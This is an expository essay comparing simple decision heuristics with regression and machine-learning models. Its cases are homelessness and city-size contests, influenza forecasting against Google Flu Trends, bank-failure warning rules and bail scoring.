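The way a sensor fails also affects how well take-the-best works. If the sensor for the first cue gets stuck and gives the same reading for both options, the rule moves on to the second cue. If the sensor gives random readings, the first cue often seems to distinguish the options, so the rule stops there with a worthless answer and never uses the reliable cues after it.

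## Prediction contests on small data sets

*How good are simple heuristics?* (Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein, 1999) reported a contest between simple rules and regression on 20 data sets. The task was always to decide which of two objects had the higher value on some scale, such as which house sold for more or which Chicago high school had the higher drop-out rate. Ten of the data sets came from a regression textbook, a source unlikely to be biased against regression. The sets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues.

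Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, explain the procedure with one of these data sets, on homelessness in 50 American cities. The table shows four of the cities, with the cues ordered from most to least valid. A 1 means the cue points to more homelessness.

| Cue | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
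| Vacancy rate below median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature above median | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unemployment above median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poverty above median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Public housing below median | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so take-the-best moves on to the vacancy rate and correctly picks Chicago. For Chicago and New York, it stops at rent control and wrongly picks New York. Tallying makes the same mistake, because New York has five 1s and Chicago has four. Each rule gets five of the six possible pairs right.

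In the real test, the researchers drew half of the cities at random and used all the pairs among them to calculate the validities. Each method then predicted which city in each pair from the other half had the higher homelessness rate. Regression estimated a rate for each city and picked the city with the higher estimate. A fourth method, Minimalist, learned only the direction of each cue and checked the cues in random order until one distinguished the two cities.

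The results across all 20 data sets were as follows.

| Method | Cues looked up per decision | Correct on the training half | Correct on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but predicted new cases less accurately than both take-the-best and tallying. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences of experienced decision theorists to guess the results before seeing them. The usual guess was that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody guessed that it would do better.

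Much of take-the-best's success comes from the order in which it checks cues. Minimalist also decides on a single cue, but it is six points less accurate because it ignores validity. The figure of 2.4 cues counts only those looked up when making decisions. Finding the order also requires recording every cue for every object in the training half.

Take-the-best's advantage over tallying is harder to explain. If cue weights fall steeply enough, no weighted sum can beat take-the-best, but Gigerenzer and colleagues found such weights in only 4 of the 20 data sets. They also propose a second condition, scarce information, which holds when N objects are described by no more than log₂ N yes-or-no cues, the minimum needed to give every object its own combination of values. By counting through the possible cases, they found that take-the-best is more accurate than tallying in most such environments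 with fewer than 1,000 objects. If the cues instead include every possible one that is imperfect but better than chance, tallying makes no errors. The homelessness data, with 50 objects and six cues, fall just outside the scarce range because log₂ 50 is about 5.6.

### How strong were the opponents?

The three-point lead over regression means less because regression was at a disadvantage in one respect. The researchers had split five of the six homelessness cues at the median, so a city with unemployment just above the median and a city with twice that rate both have a 1 in the table. Regression could have used the difference between those rates to make its predictions, while take-the-best loses little without it.

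Regression is also easy to improve on. In 1999, Martignon and Laskey ran two Bayesian methods on the same 20 problems. One was naive Bayes, which treats the cues as independent once the outcome is given. The other was a Bayesian network, which estimates from the data which cues depend on one another and needed days of computing time. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that take-the-best came within three percentage points of the network on average, with naive Bayes in between. That is impressive for a rule that a person can apply by hand, but the most complex method was still the most accurate, so these 20 data sets don't show that ignoring information beats using it well. Parpart and colleagues later found that models between a heuristic and regression did best on all 20, which supports the same conclusion.

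Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and two colleagues brought in a different set of opponents in 2003, in *Fast, frugal, and rational*. They returned to the task on which Gigerenzer and Goldstein had first tried take-the-best, which is to judge which of two German cities has the larger population. There are 83 cities and nine cues, such as whether the city has a team in the top football league. Chater and colleagues described each pair by the differences between the two cities' cue values, so that every cue was −1, 0 or 1, and they took each pair in both orders. That gave 83 × 82 = 6,806 comparisons. They trained each of these methods on part of them:

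- nearest neighbour, which finds the most similar comparison in the training set and copies its answer;
- the generalized context model, a psychological model in which all the stored comparisons vote and the more similar ones count for more;
- a neural network with nine inputs, two hidden units and one output;
- C4.5, a program that grows decision trees.

Take-the-best was the most accurate method when training data were limited, but the others became slightly more accurate with larger samples. Chater and colleagues still called its performance impressive. They concluded that the city task is a poor way to distinguish good methods from bad ones, since almost all methods score about the same on it.

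Their test was flawed, though, because they scored every method on all 6,806 comparisons, including those it had been trained on. They report that Gigerenzer and Goldstein had similarly trained on some of the cities and tested on all of them. This inflates the scores of methods that memorize their training data, and more so as the training set grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that whatever the size of the training set, a flexible model gets 80% of the comparisons it has seen right but only 68% of new ones, while a simple rule gets 74% and 72%. The rule is four points better at prediction, but the flexible model scores higher on the full set once more than 40% of the comparisons have been used for training.

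| Share of the test cases seen in training | Flexible model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| 20% | 70.4% | 72.4% |
| 40% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| 80% | 77.6% | 73.6% |

The flexible model seems to overtake the rule at 40%, although its ability to predict has not changed. In reality both methods would also improve with more data, so the effect would be less clear-cut than in this example. Chater and colleagues gave the generalized context model a further advantage by trying many values for its one adjustable setting and keeping the one with the best test score.

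Henry Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 with proper cross-validation. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, take-the-best predicted city populations more accurately than every rival at every sample size, and an analysis of the 20 older data sets showed that this was the usual result. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) plot learning curves for four of the tasks: city populations, house prices, mammal lifespans and the biodiversity of the Galápagos islands. In each, take-the-best was more accurate than nearest neighbour and two kinds of decision tree at all or most sample sizes. They add that take-the-best is bound to do poorly in some environments and against some competitors.

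Brighton was right about the test, and readers can check his reasoning themselves. But his results come from the research group that invented take-the-best, on data sets the group assembled. In this dispute, "neural network" means a model with about two dozen adjustable weights, which Chater and colleagues ran with the first settings they tried. Outperforming it is very little evidence about networks with millions of weights, though a network of that size would have difficulty learning anything from 83 cities alone.

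### Sixty-three data sets

Şimşek and Buckmann ran a larger contest in 2015, with 63 data sets of 13 to 601 objects each, on subjects including medicine, transport and sport. For their main comparison, they trained each method on a random half of the objects and tested it on all pairs of objects in the other half. Random guessing would score 0.500.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Errors per 1,000 comparisons |
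|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.747 | 253 |
| CART (a decision tree grown by an algorithm) | 0.746 | 254 |
| Take-the-best | 0.743 | 257 |
| Take-the-best with greedy cue order | 0.743 | 257 |
| Single cue | 0.734 | 266 |
| Tallying | 0.725 | 275 |

The simple rules are slightly less accurate than logistic regression here. Take-the-best makes four more errors per thousand comparisons, and someone choosing between the two for practical use could reasonably ignore that difference and decide on other grounds, such as which one the staff can check. Tallying is harder to justify because it makes 22 more errors per thousand than regression, an increase of almost 9%.

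CART does slightly better than take-the-best in this table, whereas Brighton found take-the-best ahead. The two contests share some data sets but differ in several ways that might explain the different results. For example, Şimşek and Buckmann kept numerical cues as numbers. Two cities almost never have exactly the same unemployment rate, so if a numerical cue comes first, it decides nearly every comparison and take-the-best effectively becomes a single-cue rule. This also helps explain how a rule that uses only one cue can come within 1.3 percentage points of regression, a result that Şimşek and Buckmann call remarkable.

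They also compared ordering cues by plain validity with ordering them by the greedy method, which takes overlap into account. The choice made no difference in 22 data sets. In 35, plain validity was better at some sample sizes and never worse, and the reverse was true in 4. In the remaining 2, plain validity was better at smaller sample sizes and the greedy order at larger ones. So the cruder ordering is usually safer on natural data, even though the two methods have the same average performance when trained on half the objects.

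### With very few examples

In a second experiment, Şimşek and Buckmann added one training comparison at a time and never used the same object twice, so that each comparison was independent of the others. Tallying, the weakest method in the table above, generally had the highest accuracy when there were few training comparisons.

The better of two rules can change with the amount of training data, as an invented case with three cues shows. Suppose the two options in every comparison differ on all three cues, and the cues err independently. Read in the correct direction, one cue picks the right option 90% of the time and the other two 60%. After a single training comparison, each cue has a perfect record when read in the direction that fits that comparison. The single-cue rule therefore picks a cue at random and is right on 62% of new cases. Tallying goes with the majority of the three cues,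 each of which is more likely than not to be read in the correct direction, and is right on 68%. With unlimited data, the single-cue rule uses the best cue and reaches 90%, while tallying reaches 79% because it still gives each weak cue as much weight as the good one.

Şimşek and Buckmann see their result as an answer to an old complaint that take-the-best is simple only because the hard work is done before the rule is applied. One group of critics had calculated that finding the validities for the German cities would take 30,627 pairwise comparisons. The learning curves show that a rule reaches most of its eventual accuracy after a few independent comparisons.

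The average curve covers fewer data sets as the number of training comparisons grows, because small data sets run out of objects. All 63 data sets contribute to the first point, but only 34 remain at 20 training comparisons and 11 at 100. The right-hand end therefore describes only the larger data sets, and part of the change along the curve may come from smaller ones dropping out. The claim about tallying concerns the left-hand end, where nearly all the data sets are still included.

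The claim is also new. An earlier study had reported that take-the-best was the most robust method for training sets of 3 to 10 objects, but Şimşek and Buckmann point out that it had not tested tallying with numerical cues. The choice of methods to test has thus affected both which simple rule did best and which method won overall.

### Models trained on other tables

Every competing model so far learned only from the training cases. That is a severe restriction when there are only ten, and tabular foundation models remove it. The best known, TabPFN, is a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, it uses the completed rows to predict the missing entries in the others, without adjusting its weights.

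Training of this kind works like a prior. The model has been trained on many relations between columns and outcomes, so it can give more weight to the common ones when data are scarce. If Parpart and colleagues are right that heuristics win by acting as crude priors, a model with a better prior should reduce or eliminate the heuristics' advantage on small samples. The contests on the 20 and the 63 data sets didn't include such a model, so they can't show by how much.

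People often know which way a cue points before they see any data, and simple rules can use that knowledge, while a foundation model given only a table of numbers cannot. Şimşek and Buckmann mention causal reasoning, learning from others and experience with similar problems as its sources. For example, people can guess without a sample that high unemployment goes with more homelessness, and a tally with directions chosen this way can make predictions with no training cases. A fair contest would have to provide this knowledge to both methods or to neither. If the foundation model had learned from real tables, the contest would also have to use unpublished data, because the classic data sets have been public for decades and its training data might include the answers.

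### Pairs of cities and patients at risk

An accuracy of 0.74 on pairs is closely related to the AUROC, and neither measure accounts for the threshold at which a nurse would call a doctor. Paired comparisons also have no rare outcome, because one of the two objects almost always has the higher value and it could be either one. The contests therefore can't show how many false alarms a method would raise on a ward where few patients deteriorate.

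The scoring also treats all mistakes alike. Ranking Chicago below New York loses one point, and so would ranking Los Angeles below New Orleans, although Los Angeles has nearly four times as many homeless people per million. We can't tell from the averages whether take-the-best made its four extra errors on near-ties or on cities that differ widely.

A random split of 50 cities also rules out distribution shift, since both halves come from the same country and period. Rent control, the most valid cue in the table, might predict less well if many cities later abolished it. Some of the 63 data sets include every existing case, such as all 29 islands of the Galápagos, so there are no further cases to predict.

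Before the contest began, people had also picked the cues that seemed relevant, an average of 7.7 for each of the 20 data sets. Şimşek and Buckmann open their paper with a case that shows how much choosing the right cue can achieve. In January 2009 a passenger plane lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese near LaGuardia Airport in New York, and the crew had to judge whether they could glide back. The copilot, Jeffrey Skiles, later explained that pilots in this position watch the place where they want to land instead of calculating with weight, speed, altitude and wind. If it stays still in the windshield they will reach it, and if it rises they will come down short. The crew concluded that LaGuardia was out of reach and landed on the Hudson River. According to Skiles, later simulations consistently showed that the plane would have crashed before reaching the airport.

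The pilots learned that cue in training, not from an algorithm that picked it from a table of candidates, and it works because of the geometry of a glide. They also use it in a task where each decision affects the next, since pulling the nose up changes the speed, the glide path and the view through the windshield. In these contests, each pair is a separate question, so a wrong answer to one doesn't affect the others.

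## Forecasts of influenza and bank failure tested on later years

To test a model under the conditions a forecaster faces, a researcher has to train it on everything before a certain date and test it on what came after. If the researcher instead shuffled all the weekly influenza records from 2007 to 2015 and trained the model on half of them, some weeks of the 2009 swine flu epidemic would end up in each half. The model would then be tested on an epidemic that was partly in its training data, whereas a forecaster in March 2009 could not have used records from later in that epidemic.

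In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) call the shuffled test "out-of-sample" and a test on later years or another region "out-of-population". They consider the out-of-population test much harder because it can include events that nobody foresaw.

Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, bases the choice of method on how closely the future will resemble the past. According to his stable-world principle, complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data. Chess meets these conditions because its rules stay the same and a computer can play as many practice games as it needs, but influenza does not because the virus keeps changing. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, cite a comparison by William Sherden that fits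 the principle. In it, economists forecast stable quantities such as government spending better than simple rules did, but simple rules were better for volatile ones such as interest rates. The two were about equally accurate for economic growth.

The principle is hard to test unless someone measures how stable the situation is before comparing the methods. Otherwise, whenever a simple rule does better, its supporters can say afterwards that the situation must have been unstable.

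### How much of the past to use

Gigerenzer describes a parent who must choose between letting a child swim in a river and letting the child climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, there has been one accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees. Yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. One more accident barely changes the totals, but the parent has good reason to think the river has changed and to ignore the old record.

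Old records are useful against noise but harmful after a change. An invented example puts numbers on both effects. A quantity drifts up or down at random, and the variance of each step is d. Each observation of it also contains independent noise with variance s. If we forecast the next observation by the last one, the expected squared error is

d + 2s

because the quantity moves by one step and both observations contain noise. If we use the mean of the last n observations, the error is

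s(1 + 1/n) + d(1 + (n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n))

Averaging reduces the noise in the forecast from s to s/n, but the quantity's level has changed since the older observations. The table gives the error for s = 1.

| Observations averaged | Fast drift (d = 1) | Slow drift (d = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 18.19 | 1.19 |

The last value is a much better forecast than the mean of the last ten when drift is fast, but a worse one when drift is slow. The last value beats the mean of the last n observations if d/s is greater than 6/(2n − 1), which is about 0.32 for n = 10. A forecaster can estimate d/s from past data before choosing a method, though the ratio may also change.

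Both forecasts in this example are simple rules, so the advice to use simple rules when conditions change doesn't help choose between them. Even with fast drift, the mean of the last two observations predicts better than the last one alone.

### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a weekly figure for the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but the figure arrives with a delay. In 2008 Google announced a faster method. People with flu often search for their symptoms, so Google could count those searches to estimate the current week's share almost immediately.

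*Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, explains how Google Flu Trends worked. Engineers calculated how often people in each state had typed each of 50 million common queries and compared these series with the CDC's figures. They kept the 45 queries that matched best, pooled them, and fitted a linear formula of the kind

log odds of a flu-related visit = a + b × log odds of a flu-related search

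The log odds of a proportion p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so the final formula was fairly simple. The complexity was in selecting the queries. Gigerenzer writes that the engineers tried 450 million different algorithms to do this.

Google trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 to 2008, where its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. *Social media* calls this 97% accuracy, but a high correlation doesn't mean the estimates were close to the CDC's figures. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

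The model had therefore passed a test on a later season, but that season had the same pattern as the training years, with much flu in winter and little in summer. In 2009 the swine flu began in March and peaked in October, and Google Flu Trends underestimated it for months. A search through 50 million queries can easily pick up terms that follow the calendar instead of the flu. Searches for a winter sport, for example, would rise and fall with ordinary flu but would not rise during a summer epidemic.

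Google responded by increasing the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu-related visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. One likely reason is that news reports led healthy people to search for flu out of curiosity. Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014 and shut it down in 2015. It never published the search terms, so outsiders can't check how much each cause contributed to the errors.

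### Last week's count as a forecast

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a recency rule, which has no parameters to fit and predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal last week's. They tested the rule on every week for which Google had published an estimate, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. They also tested a linear regression on last week's share, updating its two coefficients every week. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, so an estimate of 2% when the true share is 5% counts as an error of 3.

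| Forecast | Final CDC figures | First-release CDC figures |
|---|---|---|
| Recency rule | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on last week's share | about 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Always 0% | 1.8 | 1.94 |

On the final figures, the recency rule's error was about half of Google's, and the rule was more accurate in most weeks in all ten US regions. Google's first revision didn't help, as its average error was still 0.38. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried using the share from the same week a year earlier as the forecast, and the error rose to 0.73. That forecast is just as simple as the recency rule, but it relies on the same seasonal pattern that caused errors in Google's model.

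The CDC revises its figures after first publishing them, and a forecaster has only the first version. With first-release figures, the regression did better than the recency rule. The drift example would lead us to expect this, because an error in the latest figure carries over fully into the recency forecast, while a regression can give that figure less weight. The two columns are not fully comparable, though, because first-release figures are missing for many summer weeks, when there is usually little flu.

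The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity, because the methods used different information. The recency rule used last week's official count, while Google's model used only searches. The regression, which also used the count, was about as accurate as the rule. Google's model did worse mainly because it lacked that count, which a complex model could also have used.

Combining searches with recent counts is therefore a natural alternative to the recency rule. As a rough calculation, suppose the errors of the two forecasts are independent and normally distributed around zero. With first-release errors of 0.27 for the recency rule and 0.42 for Google's estimate, the best weighted average would give Google's estimate a weight of about 29% and have an error of about 0.23, 16% below the recency rule's. Google's errors did not average zero in 2011–2013, so a forecaster would first have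 to use recent counts to correct its overestimates. Gigerenzer accepts that such hybrids are possible but objects that they are less transparent.

Search data also have the advantage of being available sooner than official figures. The CDC publishes last week's figure on a Friday, so Katsikopoulos and colleagues' test assumes that the forecaster waits until the week is nearly over. A forecast made on Monday would have to use an official figure that is a week older. The recency rule can't make any forecast in a country where nobody counts flu-related visits.

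### When the average level shifts

Jennifer Castle, a commentator on the flu study, analysed what happens when the average level of a series shifts and the forecaster doesn't notice. In an invented case, the share of visits has fluctuated around 2%, and each week's deviation from that level is on average half the previous week's. The best forecast is then halfway between 2% and the latest figure. If the level jumps to 4%, both this formula and the recency rule get the first week wrong. After that, the recency rule correctly forecasts 4% on average, but the formula forecasts 3% on average until someone re-estimates it.

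Castle also cites cases in which complex models adapted to change better than simple ones. Other commentators proposed averaging several models, so that overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reply that no averaging technique can deal with a shock that nobody has detected. Their claim seems too strong, since an average that includes the recency rule would adapt at least partly after a week.

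The recency rule has a weakness that a low average error can hide. It always forecasts no change, so it is too low while an epidemic is growing and too high while it is receding. Kesten Green suggested adding part of the latest change:

forecast = last value + a × (last value − the value before it)

If the share was 2.0% one week and 2.5% the next, the recency rule (a = 0) forecasts 2.5% for the following week. Carrying the trend forward in full (a = 1) gives 3.0%. Katsikopoulos and colleagues estimated a = 0.44 from the three years before the test period, which gives 2.72%. On the later years, including the trend reduced the mean absolute error only slightly. A hospital might still prefer to include it, because the recency rule never predicts that next week will need more beds than this one.

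### Forecasts several weeks ahead

Hospitals and health departments often need forecasts more than a week ahead. In the CDC's FluSight challenge, many teams forecast influenza several weeks ahead. Gigerenzer concludes from challenges of this kind that no single model is best for all places and time spans.

He also describes a test that compared recency with four models: a neural network designed for time series, two linear models with penalties on large weights, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. None of the models predicted flu-like illness better than recency one or two weeks ahead. At three or four weeks ahead, recency was no longer competitive, and the neural network was the most accurate.

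The drift example can't explain that reversal. When drift has no direction, each further week adds the same amount, d, to the error of both the last value and the mean, so the gap between them stays constant. But an epidemic usually rises to a peak and then declines, and a model that has learned this shape benefits much more from it a month ahead than a week ahead. The network's success therefore depends on a regularity that a new virus may not follow.

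Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a comparison by Schweiger of COVID-19 forecasts in Austria. A rule that used the largest trend over any two days in the past week forecast more accurately than the government's expert team, which combined several epidemiological models. Like Green's formula, this rule can forecast a rise, so it suits a fast-growing epidemic better than plain recency does. However, this is only one comparison in one country.

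### A leverage ratio for banks

A bank's capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before lenders and depositors lose anything. Its leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. A risk-weighted ratio divides the same capital by a total in which safer assets count for less. Under Basel I, the international rules of 1988, a company loan counted in full and a mortgage counted half. A bank with £4 of capital and £100 of assets, all company loans, would double its risk-weighted ratio from 4% to 8% by swapping the loans for mortgages. Its leverage ratio would stay at 4%.

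Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, asked which figures from the end of 2006 best separated the banks that failed in the financial crisis from those that survived. Their sample covers 116 banks in 25 countries, almost all the world's banks with more than $100 billion in assets. They classified 42 as having failed between 2007 and 2009, which took some judgement because governments rescued many banks before they could default.

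For each measure, Aikman and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximised the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the leverage ratio, the resulting rule was to flag banks below 4.15%. It flagged 74% of the banks that failed and 35% of those that survived, a difference of 39 percentage points. For the risk-weighted ratio, the difference was only about 22 points. Simple measures of a bank's funding, such as loans divided by deposits, also did better than a complex one that weights each type of asset and debt.

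This comparison used Basel I's crude risk weights, so it doesn't test whether the later, finer weights would have predicted bank failure better.

Aikman and colleagues then built a fast-and-frugal tree, using economic judgement for the order of the questions and the exits:

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If yes, raise a red flag.
2. Is the stock-market value of the bank below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If yes, raise a red flag.
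3. Has the bank borrowed less than $177 billion from other financial institutions and the markets? If yes, give a green flag.
4. Are its loans below 1.4 times its deposits? If yes, give a green flag. If no, raise a red flag.

The Swiss bank UBS gets a red flag at the first question because its leverage ratio was 1.7%, although its market value and its ratio of loans to deposits looked healthy. It later needed a large rescue. The American bank Wachovia passes the first two questions with 5.6% and 20.4%, and gets a green flag at the last question with a ratio of 1.21. Its particularly large exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, contributed to its downfall, but none of the four questions covers such loans.

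| Rule | Failed banks flagged | Surviving banks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio alone | 74% | 35% |
| Four-question tree | 82% | 50% |
| Tree without question 3 | 87% | 63% |

Among 42 failing banks and 74 survivors, the full tree catches about three more failures than the leverage ratio and wrongly flags about 11 more sound banks. The tree is therefore worth using only if missing a failure is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Supervisors may well think it is, since a false alarm may lead only to a closer look at a sound bank.

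These error rates were measured on the same banks used to set the cut-offs. For a fairer comparison with logistic regression, Aikman and colleagues fitted both methods to a random 70% of the banks and tested them on the other 30%, repeating this 1,000 times. With all four measures, regression outperformed trees built by an algorithm, but not the tree based on judgement. When they left out the third measure, the algorithm's trees tended to do better than regression.

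Neither method clearly outperforms the other. The comparison also does not test them on later years, because both parts of every split come from the same crisis. Aikman and colleagues had already used the whole sample to choose the measures, and they designed their tree knowing how the crisis had unfolded. The cut-offs are published, so anyone can apply them unchanged to banks that have failed since.

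### How much history a capital rule needs

Under the Basel II rules of 2004, banks could use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. Aikman and colleagues simulated a simplified version of this approach, in which a bank estimates default rates from the past five years. They created artificial histories by drawing ten-year blocks at random from records of company defaults between 1920 and 2011.

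Capital under this approach is meant to fall short of losses only once in 1,000 years, but in the simulation it fell short about ten times as often. After a few calm years, the last wave of defaults dropped out of the five-year record, the estimated risk fell, and the bank held too little capital when defaults rose again. The Basel I rule, which requires £8 of capital for every £100 of company loans, never fell short for the whole portfolio.

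That comparison favours the fixed rule, because the bank using the model held only two-thirds as much capital. So Aikman and colleagues adjusted a second set of fixed weights, based on credit ratings, to require the same average capital as the model, and these still did better. For the riskiest loans, however, the model did better. Basel I capital fell short in 30% of years, compared with about 6% for the model, because £8 of capital per £100 of loans is far too little for borrowers who default so often.

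Discarding old data helped with flu but was harmful for banks. A flu forecaster can correct an error when the next week's figure arrives, but a bank whose data no longer include the last crisis may discover its mistake only after the next one has used up its capital. In the simulation, the model needed about 20 years of data to fall short no more than once in 1,000 years.

Aikman and colleagues also added a simple rule to the model, setting a floor under the estimated default rate at half its long-run average. With that floor, capital never fell short except for the riskiest class of loans, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the fixed weights.

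Complex methods may need even more history in investment. Victor DeMiguel and two colleagues compared methods that calculate the best mix of investments with a rule that puts the same amount into each. Aikman and colleagues report that DeMiguel's team estimated that, with 25 assets, the complex methods need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform the equal split. Few companies or markets stay similar for nearly that long.

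### Banks that adapt to the rule

A fitted model can carry over a pattern that has ended, as Google's did with the winter peak and the five-year default model did with calm years. Fixed rules can also become outdated. Under Basel I, a mortgage required half as much capital as a company loan, regardless of the borrower. This became a much worse approximation of the relative risk when banks bought large amounts of subprime mortgages, but the rule did not change.

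Regulating banks by their leverage ratio can make the ratio a less reliable sign of safety. If a supervisor relies on the ratio alone, a bank can keep it constant while replacing safe assets with riskier ones that pay more. Aikman and colleagues found that the ratio separated failing from surviving banks less well in the United States, where most banks already faced a legal limit on leverage. This could be because banks shifted to riskier assets, but the limit could also have weakened the signal by making banks' ratios more alike.

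Aikman and colleagues answer that banks will try to get around any rule, and that supervisors can detect this more easily when the rule is simple. They also recommend using the leverage ratio alongside risk-weighted requirements, so that a bank can't satisfy both just by moving into assets with low risk weights or just by taking more risk per pound of assets. In *The more the merrier?*, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) applied threshold rules, singly and in combination, to banks' figures from 2005 and 2006 to see which would have identified the later failures. They conclude that the results generally support a small set of different requirements.

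There is still disagreement about how strict the leverage limit should be. Phillips, Aikman and Vickers (2026), in *The Bank of England's capital mistake?*, discuss a December 2025 decision that may signal a weaker limit in Britain. A weaker limit would give more influence to the risk weights, and the leverage ratio is meant to be a safeguard for when those weights are wrong.

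## Bail and re-arrest predictions tested on court records

Researchers knew the outcome of every case in the tests on influenza and large banks, but court records lack some outcomes because of the judges' own decisions. After an arrest in the United States, a judge either releases the defendant until trial or sets bail, a sum of money that many defendants can't pay. Someone who stays in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether that person would have come. An article from the Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, notes that only lenient mistakes come to light, which may push decision-makers towards harshness.

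The missing outcomes can also reverse a comparison between two rules. In an invented example with 200 defendants, rule A releases the 100 who are young and have never missed a court date. Rule B releases the other 100, who are older and have each missed one court date.

| | Released by judges | Of these, missed court | Detained by judges | Of these, would have missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
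| Young, none missed before | 90 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Older, one missed before | 50 | 5 | 50 | 25 |

Rule A is better, because if judges had released everyone, 20 of the young group and 30 of the older group would have missed court. Rule B looks twice as good when only released defendants are counted, because 20% of the young group and 10% of the older group missed court. The judges had released the more reliable half of the older group, based on something they noticed in court that nobody recorded. In real records the last column is blank, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court.

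### Select, regress and round

In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) studied 165,000 cases of non-violent offences from one large city between 2010 and 2015. The law there allowed judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. Jung and colleagues built an integer scoring system in three steps.

1. Select. Starting with no features, add the one that most improves the fit, then the next, until there are k of them.
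2. Regress. Fit a logistic regression to those k features, with a penalty that shrinks the weights and can set some to zero.
3. Round. Rescale the weights β so that the largest has size M, and round each to the nearest whole number: w_j = round(M · β_j / max|β|).

If the fitted weights are 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3, and M is 3, rescaling gives 3, 1.75 and −0.75, and rounding gives 3, 2 and −1.

The method first produced a score with five features. One gave three points for unstable housing, which may predict missed court dates but would also count against poor defendants. After talks with the prosecutor's office, Jung and colleagues kept only age and previous missed court dates, so the feature selection was partly manual.

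| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

The rule is to release anyone with three points or fewer. This covers everyone who has never missed a court date, people over 30 who have missed one, and people over 50 whatever their record.

Jung and colleagues estimated what share of defendants would miss court under this rule. They used the recorded outcome wherever the rule and the judge agreed. For the other defendants, they used the probability of missing court predicted by a second model, which was fitted to separate cases. In their illustration with five defendants, the rule and the judge agree on three, one of whom missed court. The model predicts probabilities of 70% and 30% for the remaining two defendants, so the estimated rate is (1 + 0.7 + 0.3)/5, or 40%.

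| | Released without bail | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 69% | 13.3% |
| Two-feature rule | 79% | 13.0% (estimate) |

The rule would therefore set bail for a third fewer defendants. An earlier version, *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (2017), reported that judges could set bail for half as many. Its rule used weights up to 10 and a threshold that released 84% of defendants, with an estimated 13.6% missing court. The two claims are compatible because the earlier rule releases more defendants, with slightly more missed court dates.

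The estimates assume that defendants with the same record are equally likely to return, whatever the judge decided. This assumption fails in the invented example. To test it, Jung and colleagues repeated the estimate on each judge's cases separately. It stayed between about 12% and 14%, even for judges who agreed with the rule nearly 80% of the time, whose cases left few outcomes to guess. They also calculated how the estimate would change if a hidden trait, such as making a sympathetic impression, doubled the odds of release and either doubled or halved the odds of missing court. The estimate typically moved by half a percentage point, or by about one point when the trait's effects were threefold.

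Half a point is more than the 0.3-point drop in missed court dates, so that drop may not be real. The finding of ten extra releases per 100 defendants, at roughly the same rate of missed dates, is better supported. But the test doesn't cover hidden traits as strong as the one in the invented example. Suppose half the defendants with a certain record have a trait that triples their odds of release and lowers their chance of missing court from 30% to 12.5%, and judges release half of the whole group. The released defendants would miss court 19% of the time, and the detained ones would miss it 24% of the time if released, compared with 10% and 50% in the invented example.

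### How much of a learned model's gain does a simple rule capture?

Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues published the best-known estimate for a learned model in 2018, using cases from New York City. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from the whole range of predicted risk. If they had started with the defendants at highest predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing 48% as many additional people.

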